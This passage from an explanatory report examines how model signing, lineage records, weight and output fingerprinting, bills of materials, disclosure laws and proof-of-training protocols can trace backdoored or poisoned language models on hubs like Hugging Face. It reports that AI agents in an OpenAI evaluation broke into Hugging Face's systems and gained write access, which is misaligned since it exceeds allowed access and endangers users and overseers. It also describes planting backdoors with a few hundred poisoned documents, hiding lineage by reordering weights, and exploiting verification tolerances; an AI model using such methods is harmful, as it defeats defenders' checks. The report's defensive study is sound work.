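NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face might eventually change this. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the company's chief executive promises to improve the platform's safety and model evaluation but doesn't mention signatures. The purchase also still needed regulators' approval in December 2026, according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026).

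NVIDIA has released more than 500 models on Hugging Face. An OMS signature doesn't depend on where the files are stored, so a signature from NGC would also verify an identical copy on Hugging Face.

### The July 2026 breach

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. If they had altered a popular model, the change could have reached many users at once.

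The available evidence suggests that the intruders didn't tamper with public models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of such tampering and said that the company had checked its own published software and found it clean. A later, fuller account, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, stated that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but that the attack had not affected any customer-facing models.

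The agents had obtained write permissions and accessed a small number of source-code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to the software it shipped, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that this doesn't mean the agents couldn't have made any. The summary does not say that the permissions extended to hosted models.

These conclusions come from Hugging Face's investigation, which outside specialists supported. There is no particular reason to doubt them, but a user who downloaded a model that week could check it independently only if the developer had signed it or the user had saved its hash earlier. A hash on the hub's page would not have been enough, because an intruder might have replaced that too.

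A signature made with a key that the hub never held would have let the user check the files that same day instead of waiting for the investigation. CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised hub altering a model. That is true only if users verify the signature and know from a source other than the hub whose signature to expect.

Kaggle's arrangement protects less well against this kind of breach. Kaggle vouches for each uploader's identity, so an intruder who controlled its login system might obtain valid signatures in anyone's name. The public log would help investigators find those signatures afterwards, but users would already have seen a reassuring label.

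### What a valid signature leaves open

Signing a backdoored model works the same way as signing a clean one. The Mir2k account, whose Hugging Face models contained a hidden Windows program, could have signed both its original files and the versions with poisoned templates. An honest developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned text would also produce a valid signature. A signature can reveal only changes made after the signer computed the hashes, although Red Hat lists protection against dataset poisoning among the benefits of signing. Sharif notes in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, that Sigstore's signatures on model files don't cover where the training data came from.

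The timing of a signature matters because it can't reveal changes made before signing. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them. If an insider altered a model between the end of training and signing, NVIDIA would sign the altered version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as soon as training ends, and considers a second signature at publication worthwhile.

Users also have to decide whether to trust the signer. CoSAI suggests deciding this before checking the signature, and trusting a signer less if its claims turn out to be false. The risk of losing trust gives well-known companies a reason to be careful, but it has little effect on someone who can abandon one account and open another for free.

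#### Misleading names

A signature is useful only if the user checks it against the right identity. Whoever made the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed it and included verification instructions with an email address that looked like OpenAI's. A user who followed those instructions would have seen verification succeed. To catch the fraud, the user would have needed to get the correct identity from OpenAI itself.

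Account names can also change owners. If a developer deletes an account and the hub lets someone else register the same name, old links and scripts may download the new owner's files. Users who check for a signature under the original developer's email address or key would notice the change, since the new owner couldn't produce one. But if the signature identifies the signer only by account name on the hub, the new owner might be able to produce a valid one. A hub that signs on behalf of its users should therefore tie signatures to an account number that it never reassigns.

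Email addresses have a similar weakness. If a company closes and its web domain expires, whoever buys the domain can receive its email and may be able to log in as its former staff. The date in Sigstore's log would help, because a user could reject any signature made after the company closed.

#### Derivatives and unsigned models

The original developer's signature doesn't cover the new weights that quantizing or fine-tuning produces. CoSAI says that whoever makes a derivative should sign it as a new model. On Hugging Face, where third parties upload many of the quantized models, a great many people would have to sign their work.

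Quantization has a workaround that takes fairly little compute. A user can download the signed original, verify it and quantize it themselves, which requires no further training. The user can't recreate someone else's fine-tune this way because they don't have the training data.

Most models presumably have no signature, so the lack of one is hardly suspicious. Suppose that a share s of honest uploaders sign their models and that malicious uploaders never do. Finding no signature then multiplies the odds that a model is malicious by

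1 / (1 − s)

If malicious uploaders never sign, a missing signature raises the odds that a model is malicious by an amount that depends on how many honest uploaders sign. If 0.21% of them do, matching the share of repositories with signed commits in the 2023 study, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.002. If 95% did, the factor would be 20, and a hub could reasonably warn users about every unsigned model. Malicious uploaders would then have a strong reason to sign too, which would reduce the factor, but each signature would leave a record of an identity.

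### From signatures to signed claims

CoSAI describes three maturity levels for organisations that adopt signing. At the basic level, an organisation signs the model as a set of files, as NVIDIA does on NGC. Users can then check who signed the files and whether they have changed since.

The second level links signatures together. Someone who fine-tunes a model signs the new model and a reference to its exact parent, and perhaps to its other dependencies. If every developer in a chain did this, a user could follow the signatures back from a quantized fine-tune to the original. If investigators later found a backdoor in the original, they could also search for signed derivatives that might have inherited it.

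At the most advanced level, developers sign detailed claims, or attestations, about how they made a model and what properties it has. They might attest that a certain process and certain inputs produced the model, or that it achieved a certain score on a benchmark. The company using the model can then set rules that software enforces automatically, such as accepting models only from approved signers and rejecting any in the pickle format.

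Maruseac and colleagues describe the fields for this extra information as future work, so the initial version of OMS mainly serves the basic level. An organisation also depends on others to reach a higher level. It can't trace a model's whole history if the original developer signed only the files, and CoSAI acknowledges that systems will have to cope with such gaps.

Even at the most advanced level, the signature proves only who made the claim, so a developer can sign a false benchmark score. But after signing, the developer can't easily deny having made the claim or quietly change it.

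### What the firm would learn

Suppose the owner of the unknown account had signed the quantized fine-tune the firm wants to use. The firm could confirm that its download was exactly what the owner signed, even if an intruder had since broken into the hub. It could also check that future updates came from the same signer.

How much more the firm learned would depend on the signer's identity. An email address at a known company would give the firm someone to contact, and possibly someone to hold responsible. The firm would learn almost nothing about the person behind the model from a free email account created the week before. Either way, it would not know whether the model had a backdoor or really descended from the well-known one.

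If only the original developer had signed, checking the download against that signature would be pointless, because even an honest fine-tune would fail.

The original signature would still let the firm download the original model and be confident that the files were authentic. That would give it a better baseline for the comparisons that some detectors need. If the original model was good enough for the firm's work, the firm could also quantize that model itself instead of using the stranger's fine-tune.

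If the parent model's developer and the uploader both signed their models, the uploader's signature could include the parent's hash, as in CoSAI's second level. The firm could then confirm that the named parent was the authentic original. But it would still have only the uploader's word that the downloaded weights came from that parent, because anyone can copy a famous model's hash into a manifest and sign it.

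## What records would make weights and training data traceable?

The uploader's claim that a file descends from a well-known model would be easier to believe if everyone who worked on the model had kept records. Provenance is the full record of who made a model, from what data and by what steps. Lineage is the part of that record that lists the models it descends from. The firm's quantized fine-tune has a trail of seven links.

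| Link | What to record | Who could record it | What breaks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Account, date, hash of every file | The hub | Nobody can tell which version the firm received |
| Quantization | Hash of the input model, tool, settings | The person who quantized it, or the tool itself | Nobody can repeat the conversion and compare the results |
| Fine-tuning | Hash of the parent, dataset versions, settings | The fine-tuner | Investigators can't tell what the fine-tuner added |
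| Base model | Developer, release, hash | The original developer | A warning about the base model doesn't reach its derivatives |
| Training run | Code, settings, order of the data, checkpoints | The original developer | Nobody can find out when a behaviour first appeared |
| Datasets | Version, hash, filters, share of the mixture | Dataset maintainers and the developer | Nobody knows which models used a poisoned version |
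| Original sources | Web address, date of retrieval, licence, saved copy | Whoever collected the data | Nobody can see what a page contained at the time |

Suppose someone discovers that a recipe website served poisoned pages for one week. With complete records, an investigator could find the dataset versions that included those pages, the models trained on them, and every fine-tune and quantized copy made from those models. A gap at any link would stop the search. If each link independently had a 90% chance of a good record, a trail of seven links would be intact in about 48% of cases (0.9^7).

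The people who modify a model have often never met. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification, sometimes in several countries. This makes it easier for one participant to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to work out who is responsible.

### What Hugging Face records now

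The hub records a model's lineage mainly in the optional `base_model` field. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models had a parent listed. A model trained from scratch has no parent to list, but few uploaders can afford to train one.

Studies disagree about how many models have a model card. Horwitz and colleagues say in one passage that over 50% of models lack a card, and in another that over 60% do. Later the same year, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found cards for 67% of models. The two studies may have counted differently, and the hub was growing quickly. A card can also contain almost no information (the shortest was 11 characters long), so the exact share matters less than it seems.

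Model cards sometimes name the parent in ordinary prose. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 cases in which the parent was known, using cards without their structured metadata. A simple program listed the model names in each card in order of appearance. The list included the correct parent in 54.3% of cases, almost always as the first name. This rate is probably lower across the whole hub, because a benchmark can only include models whose parents somebody has documented.

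Some records are present but misleading. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared the licences of 320,065 parents and children and found that 15% of the pairs differed. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. For example, children of Google's Gemma models often carried the MIT licence, which has none of Gemma's restrictions on use. Some of these changes may breach the parent's terms, so a firm that relied on the child's licence could break the parent's without knowing it.

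No study seems to have measured how often models name the wrong parent. Measuring this would require independent evidence of each model's true parent, which takes work to gather. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, researchers paid trained annotators $25 an hour to record the derivations, training methods and data sources of 2,875 models. These made up about 0.15% of the hub but almost half of all downloads. Good records are therefore affordable for the most popular models, but nobody is likely to compile them for an unknown developer's fine-tune.

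### Inferring the parent from the weights

Researchers can sometimes reconstruct missing lineage records from the models' weights. Training from scratch begins with random numbers, so two independently trained models have unrelated weights even if their architectures are identical. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to the original's.

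The tool described in *modelDNA* samples about half a million weights of each type from the same positions in two models, and calculates the cosine between them:

cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² × √Σyᵢ²)

The tool scores identical weights 1 and unrelated weights close to 0. A four-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Quantization barely affects this score, though it makes comparing hashes useless. The tool needed to read only 149 megabytes of the 4.4-gigabyte file.

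It combines the cosine with three other comparisons, such as how widely the weights vary in each layer, and converts the results into a probability. It reports a match at 0.9 or above, and suggestive but inconclusive evidence between 0.5 and 0.9.

In a test on 13 models with eight candidate parents, the tool picked the right parent every time. It also raised no false matches among 107 pairs from different families. The researchers took the true parents from developers' documentation because they wanted to check the `base_model` field. But the test was so small that a tool that found the right parent only 79% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting all 13 right, and one with a false-match rate of 2.8% would have a similar chance of raising no false matches among the 107 pairs.

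The firm could run this tool on its download in a few minutes and probably confirm the base model, if it is among the 37 in the tool's reference database. But at four bits, rounding errors are about as large as the changes from light fine-tuning, so the tool can't distinguish a lightly fine-tuned model from a plain quantized copy. An uploader could advertise a carefully trained legal assistant and deliver the base model without any fine-tuning, or hide a backdoor in changes too small for the tool to detect.

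Comparing weights doesn't reveal every form of descent. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The two share no weights, so a comparison can't connect them. The tool also compares models layer by layer, so it found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

A dishonest uploader can hide a match by reordering the units inside a network, along with their connections, which puts the weights in different positions without changing the network's answers. One of the four comparisons uses singular values, which measure how strongly a grid of weights stretches its inputs in different directions, and reordering doesn't change them. Still, *modelDNA* warns that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had considered robust.

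Even a strong statistical match can fail to settle a dispute. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. The group's analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party was able to rerun it. If Huawei had kept a record during training that outsiders could check, it would have been far better evidence.

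#### Merged models

A merged model has several parents, and the sampled weights can sometimes reveal how much each contributed. Merging is roughly a weighted average, so the merged model's sample y should be close to the same average of its parents' samples:

y ≈ Σ αᵢxᵢ, with Σ αᵢ = 1

The tool estimates each parent model's share αᵢ by finding the best fit. For one merge with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still reported the result as ambiguous, because two of the parents were so similar that other explanations fitted almost as well.

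The user has to give the tool a list of possible parents. When one model's true parent was missing from the list, the tool assigned a share of 0.44 to one of the model's grandparents. The shares then described the model's more distant ancestry, not how it was made.

### Inferring the parent from the answers

A tester who can't download a model can compare its answers with those of a possible parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, ask both models to continue T random prompts and count how often they choose the same next token:

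μ = (number of matching tokens) / T

The prompts must not have an obvious continuation. Almost any English model would complete "To be or not to" with "be", so a match on that prompt is not evidence of shared ancestry.

No fixed agreement rate μ proves descent, because unrelated models also agree on some prompts. The method therefore measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models as well. If the suspect matches its alleged parent on 400 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 250, a statistical test would show that the difference is much too large to be chance.

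Among more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the test found 80 to 90% of all parent-child pairs, and 90 to 95% of the pairs it identified were correct. The largest of these models had four billion weights, half as many as the firm's. Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy fine-tuning can erase the similarity and that poorly chosen controls can distort the result. They also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. Because μ is the same in both directions, it doesn't by itself show which of two models came first.

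Other methods use more than the top answer. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) compares how two models' probabilities change when the tester slightly alters a prompt. It found the right parent for all 22 models in its benchmark, even with close relatives among the candidates. With 22 cases, the true success rate could still be as low as 87%. Most of the benchmark's answer key came from structured records such as the hub's family trees and `base_model` entries, so it mainly covers models that were already easy to trace.

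*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) presents a method for recovering whole family trees of models, intended for someone who wants to adopt a public model. The adopter could calculate the probabilities that the method needs, but must also know every task that anyone in the family fine-tuned for. They would have to find those tasks in model cards, which may not exist.

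A firm that wants to know which models could have passed a backdoor to its own may find a list of possible ancestors more useful than one best guess. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that returns a set of models, and the test is designed so that the set contains every true relative with at least a chosen probability. If a model in the set later turned out to have a backdoor, the firm would know to check its own model.

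### Identifying the training data

If the firm identified the base model, it would next need to know what data that model was trained on. A dataset's name isn't enough, because maintainers add and remove documents without changing the name, so two developers who report training on the same dataset may have used different text. A record also needs a version number and a hash of the files. It should list the filters the developer applied and how often each part of the data appeared, because a developer may discard half of one dataset and repeat another four times.

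Data from the web is harder to trace. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pages separately. If a website closes, someone can buy its old domain and put different content at the same addresses without changing the list. A hash of each original page would reveal the substitution, but recovering the original text would require a saved copy.

A dataset's licence may cover the collection without giving anyone rights to the individual pages. A useful record would list the licence of each source and mark the sources that have none.

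Hubs record little of this information reliably. *AtlasNLP* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 900,000 datasets, and that at least 80 to 85% of them lack basic labels for language and task. Uploaders who leave out the language probably haven't recorded where each document came from.

Model developers have also become less open about data. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the share of downloads that went to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, so outsiders could not inspect the data behind most downloads in 2025. These figures track downloads, so the drop partly reflects a move from small, older models to large language models.

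### What fully open models disclose

A few organisations publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, releases its OLMo language models with their training data, code and many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. In 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus with its weights, checkpoints, training code and the scripts that prepared the data. They also removed text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, including text collected before those sites opted out.

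If a model is released with its training data, a researcher who suspects that "lighthouse" is a trigger can search the data for it and read what follows. The Allen Institute also offers a tool that finds passages from OLMo's answers in the model's training data. Neither search is possible when only the weights are released.

Storage is a fairly small part of the cost of keeping these records. Apertus was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes each, that is 60 terabytes of text, which fits on a few large hard disks. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, there are 15 billion documents, and a list with a 32-byte hash for each would take 480 gigabytes.

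Using the record to repeat the training costs much more. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight per token, or 6.3 × 10^24 for the largest Apertus model, which has 70 billion weights. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, that takes about 4.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, the bill would be almost $9 million, so few people could afford to repeat the run even though anyone is allowed to.

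Developers must also track and document data that a less careful company would just download, and they may have to leave out useful text that they aren't allowed to share. Even then, the records for a fully open base model cover only part of a derived model's history. If a stranger fine-tunes OLMo on private data and uploads the result, the records won't include the fine-tuning data, which is the part that matters most to the firm.

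### Bills of materials and build records

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began as lists of software components and later added fields for models and datasets.

in-toto and SLSA focus on how someone produced a file. An in-toto attestation is a signed statement about a file, which it identifies by its hash. SLSA defines the contents of one such statement, including the build's inputs, its settings and the system that carried it out. CoSAI describes the corresponding claim for models as having four parts: the model, the process, the inputs and the identity of whoever vouches for them.

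| Entry | SPDX | CycloneDX | in-toto with SLSA | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anyone with the file |
| Parent model | As a relationship | As an ancestor | As a build input | Anyone with both models, approximately |
| Training datasets | As a relationship | In its model-card fields | As build inputs | Anyone with the data can check its hash, but not that the developer used it |
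| Training settings | Yes | Yes | As build parameters | Someone who can observe or repeat the training |
| Licence | Yes | Yes | No standard field | Anyone who can find the parent's licence |
| Known limitations | Yes | Yes | No standard field | Testers, in part |
| System that ran the training | Optional | Optional | Required | Anyone who trusts that system's signature |

The formats can work together, since an in-toto attestation can contain a bill of materials. OMS, the signing format described earlier, stores its list of hashes as an in-toto statement, and CoSAI notes that developers could add more fields to it. The choice of format therefore matters less than who fills it in. A developer can omit a poisoned dataset and still produce a valid file in any of these formats, so proving that a record is true is a separate problem.

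Most hub repositories don't contain enough information to fill in these formats. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, using a tool that gathers public information from a repository and writes a CycloneDX file.

| Field | Share of models |
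|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Source-code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risks | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |

The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, but this makes the files look more complete than they were. No model scored below 46.6, because the tool gives many points for entries that every repository has, such as a name and a download address. Nearly every file had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A company that required suppliers to provide a bill of materials could easily receive thousands of valid files with almost no useful information.

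Eleven fields, including those for training and intended use, were empty in every file. Uploaders' omissions can't fully explain this, since some model cards do describe these. The tool probably failed to extract the descriptions, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its limitations may have affected the results. Their figures for the other fields may be somewhat low for the same reason.

The fields they counted don't include a parent model, which may be the most valuable entry for tracing backdoors, particularly if it contains the parent's hash. A hub could then search for every derivative that listed that hash.

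### What disclosure laws require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, providers list the main public datasets, the types of other data, and the top 10% of scraped web domains by volume. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

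Open-source developers must also publish the summary, though the Act excuses them from some technical documentation unless their model poses what it calls systemic risk.

This rule doesn't cover most people who modify models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Suppose the firm's eight-billion-weight base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would take about 1/50,000 of that threshold, so the unknown account wouldn't have to disclose anything under this rule.

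California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and covers more people. Developers of generative AI available to Californians must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, when the developer collected the data, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. The law also covers anyone who substantially modifies a system, which can include fine-tuning, and it has no general exemption for open-source or small developers. On its face it could apply to the firm's uploader, though it would be hard to enforce against an anonymous account.

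Neither law would let anyone trace a poisoned document. Souly and colleagues showed that attackers can plant a backdoor with a few hundred documents, which they could put on a site too small for the European list. Even if the summary named the site, it wouldn't show which pages the developer downloaded or on what day. California's law doesn't require document hashes or exact dataset versions either. The EU wrote its rule mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and a list of large websites is much more useful for that purpose.

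### Should developers disclose everything?

Developers object that their choice of data is a trade secret. The objection is serious for a company that has spent millions finding a good mixture, since a rival could copy it without paying for the experiments. Developers could compromise by publishing hashes of the documents without the text. Someone who found a poisoned page could then check whether it was in the training data, while competitors would learn much less. But changing a single character changes a hash, so the developer would also have to say exactly how it cleaned the text. Rivals could still reconstruct part of the dataset by testing pages they already had.

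Developers who publish their training sources also make it easier for authors to sue them for copyright infringement, while those who stay silent may avoid the same claims. Supporters of disclosure reply that authors can't enforce their rights if they don't know who used their work. That is a good reason to require disclosure from everyone, but a voluntary scheme would put developers who disclose at a disadvantage.

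Privacy is harder to reconcile with a permanent record. Text from the web contains names, addresses and medical details, and publishing the whole dataset spreads them further. If someone asks for their data to be deleted, the developer can't both erase it and keep a copy for investigators. Replacing the text with hashes doesn't fully solve this, because anyone can guess a short sentence about a person, hash it and look for a match. Restricting access to vetted researchers would reduce the risk, although the public would then have to rely on those researchers.

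Requiring detailed records could drive away the volunteers who produce many of the hub's derivatives. This objection is strongest for fine-tuners who assemble examples from dozens of places. It is much weaker for quantization, where the software could automatically record in the output which file it read and which settings it used. Fine-tuning libraries already do something similar. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found wording that indicates automatic generation in the model cards of about 30% of derivatives. If the same libraries added the hashes of the parent model and the dataset, many uploaders would produce useful lineage records without extra work.

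### Using a complete record to find a backdoor

Suppose the firm has a complete record and notices that its model praises turnips whenever someone mentions a lighthouse. It can test the base model with the same prompts. If the base model also praises turnips, the backdoor probably came from there. If it doesn't, the firm should look first at the fine-tuning data.

Checkpoints can narrow the search further. If the base model's developer saved 1,000 of them and the behaviour persisted once it had appeared, the firm could test the middle one, discard half the range, and repeat. About ten tests would identify the two checkpoints between which the model learned the behaviour. If the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 15 billion would still lie between those checkpoints, but a computer can easily search them for "lighthouse".

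This can fail. Hu and colleagues' backdoor rarely worked until after clean fine-tuning, so an investigator who tested the base model could wrongly clear it and blame the fine-tuner. The search also depends on the poisoned documents containing the trigger in a recognisable form, and they may not if the trigger is a topic or a situation.

If the firm has never seen the backdoor triggered, the record helps much less. The firm has no word to search for, and reading 15 billion documents at one per second would take about 475 years. Automatic filters could remove obviously strange text, but Wu and colleagues' poisoned examples looked less surprising than the clean ones. The firm could still check whether its model descends from one in which someone else has found a backdoor. If no one has reported a problem with the model's ancestors or datasets, the firm knows where the model came from but can't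 be sure how it will behave.

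## Can a developer prove which data and training produced a model?

A provenance record can have a valid signature and still be false, because neither the signature nor the hashes show that the listed files produced the weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a model.

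The most direct check is to repeat the training and see whether it produces the same weights. For a large base model, this would take as much compute as the original training, so researchers have mostly looked for ways to verify only part of the process.

### Rerunning a sample of the training

Training is a long series of steps, each of which uses a small batch of examples to adjust the weights a little. Anyone with the weights from before a step, the batch and the settings can repeat that step without repeating the earlier ones.

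*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed that developers hash all this information, sign the result, and reveal parts of it when a verifier asks. This works only if repeating a training step always gives the same result, which it often doesn't. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed a version that allows for small differences between the results.

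In their scheme, the developer saves a checkpoint every k steps and records the settings, the examples in each batch and their hashes. It signs and publishes an encrypted copy, so it can't quietly rewrite the record later. The verifier chooses a segment between two checkpoints, loads the earlier one, repeats the k steps and accepts the segment if

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where W′ₜ₊ₖ is the verifier's result, Wₜ₊ₖ is the developer's later checkpoint, d is the distance between them and δ is the tolerance. If the developer secretly trained on something else in that segment, the distance should be too large.

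The verifier also has to check that the record starts from random weights. Otherwise a cheat could present a finished backdoored model as the random starting point and record a few honest training steps from there. Jia and colleagues test whether the starting weights look random. A small image classifier's weights failed this test after an average of seven training steps, so a finished model would be unlikely to pass.

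A fine-tune legitimately starts from finished weights, so its developer must also supply a proof for the base model. The firm's uploader could do this only if the base model's developer had kept a proof. Storage is also a burden, since 1,000 checkpoints of an eight-billion-weight model take up 16 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

### Why two honest runs give different weights

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 16-bit arithmetic, where the largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in that order gives 1. Adding the last two first gives −65,503, which is rounded to −65,504 because the format can't store it, so the total is 0.

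A GPU, the kind of chip used to train most models, splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and different GPUs split them differently. Badash and colleagues report a short multiplication that gives 0 on an NVIDIA L40S GPU and 0.0020 on an NVIDIA A100.

These differences build up because each training step starts from the weights that the previous one produced. Jia and colleagues measured them on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single training step of their image classifier gave a difference of about 0.001. Repeating all 78,000 steps, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, gave about 0.96. The software's deterministic mode only reduced this to about 0.57.

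A verifier therefore has to compare short segments and accept small differences. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, some of whom had helped to invent the scheme, showed that cheats can exploit both this tolerance and the practice of checking only some segments. They concluded that nobody yet knows how to build a provably robust version.

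Tolerating small differences is particularly risky with backdoors. Tanveer's attack on Phi-2 changed hardly any of the model's weights. Choi and colleagues say their protocol, which also has a tolerance, can't detect small direct changes to the weights.

### Getting identical results on different machines

A verifier who could reproduce every digit would need no tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes training with more digits than the final model needs and rounding after each layer. Rounding usually removes small differences between GPUs. But if one GPU calculates 2.4999 and another calculates 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the verifier copies those choices.

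With this log, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights when they trained an image classifier and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The GPT-2 log needed about 20 megabytes per step. A dishonest developer could falsify the log, but could only use this to choose between neighbouring values in a few close cases. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, but leave a full analysis to later work.

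Exact agreement also makes disputes easier to settle. If an auditor repeats the whole run and gets different final weights, the two sides can compare hashes of the checkpoint from halfway through. If the hashes match, the disagreement began in the second half. Halving the remaining range each time, they can narrow a run with 100,000 checkpoints to a single disputed segment in about 17 comparisons, and a judge can rerun that segment with little compute.

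Gensyn, a company that wants to train models on a network of other people's GPUs, makes every machine add numbers in the same order, which can be slow. *Verde* (2025) reports that the method took about three times as long for small matrix multiplications and up to four times as long to train DistilBERT, a small language model. At that stage, it worked only on a single GPU.

In September 2026 Gensyn released a model that it had trained this way on a cluster. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), the company's own account, describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights, published with its training data, code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay any step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor, and should get exactly the published numbers. One undisclosed document in a batch would almost certainly change those numbers.

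Badash and colleagues imitate the developer's GPU without changing the training, so the developer loses no speed. They worked out how three generations of NVIDIA GPUs order and round their sums, and reproduced the GPUs' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. The auditor only has to know which GPU the developer used. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in training, but an auditor would have to match all the other operations too.

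### How much does the verifier have to rerun?

Suppose the verifier can detect any false segment by rerunning it, and selects each segment with a probability of 1%. If the developer falsified one segment, the chance of catching it is 1%. If the developer falsified m segments, the chance of selecting at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^m

| Falsified segments | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
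| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 299 | 95% |

This check would almost certainly catch a developer who used a different dataset throughout a long run, but a backdoor may need only one false segment. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Pythia with five poisoned batches in a run of 143,000. The check would miss those batches 99% of the time if they all fell within one segment, and 95% of the time even if every batch were its own segment. To have a 95% chance of catching a single false segment, the verifier has to rerun 95% of the training.

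Donaghy and colleagues want many people to share the work. If 100 auditors each reran a random 1% of the segments, they would have about a 63% chance of catching one false segment. If they divided the segments among themselves instead, they would be certain to catch it, provided that they were all honest. A dishonest developer could volunteer under another name to check the false segment, so each segment should have several auditors. The firm's obscure fine-tune probably wouldn't attract enough volunteers, though a famous model might.

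### Did the developer use the listed data?

Choi and colleagues looked for a test cheap enough to run on every segment. It relies on the fact that a language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. For an example d and weights W, they calculate

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

A high value suggests that the model has partly memorised d. If the record is genuine, memorisation of each segment's data should peak at the checkpoint saved immediately after that segment. The researchers found this pattern in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens and saved every 1,000 steps. Invented checkpoints and a record that joined two different training runs both disturbed the pattern. Testing 1% of the data was enough to see this, and took about 1.3% as much computation as the training.

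The protocol also stops developers from freely choosing the starting weights and the order of the data. Both depend on a hash of the whole dataset, so changing one letter in one document changes both. This makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that would have led to the same final weights.

The memorisation test can show that a developer skipped much of the listed data, but it can't reveal secret additions because the verifier doesn't have the extra text to test. Large additions did show up in the weights, which moved suspiciously far when the researchers added computer code amounting to 5% of one segment. Rerunning the segment confirmed the problem. But they say that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, and that the method can't yet spot inserted backdoors. The method is useful for checking whether a record is broadly true, which matters for questions about a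 model's licence or general content.

### Checking each step for poison

In *PoTS*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) designed a protocol called Proof-of-Training-Steps specifically to detect backdoors. It is meant to help an organisation catch a dishonest employee while training is still under way. After each step, the trainer reports the new weights and the batch that supposedly produced them. The auditor repeats the step on that batch but updates only the network's last layer, which predicts the next token. If the trainer secretly used poisoned examples, the auditor's last layer should differ from the trainer's.

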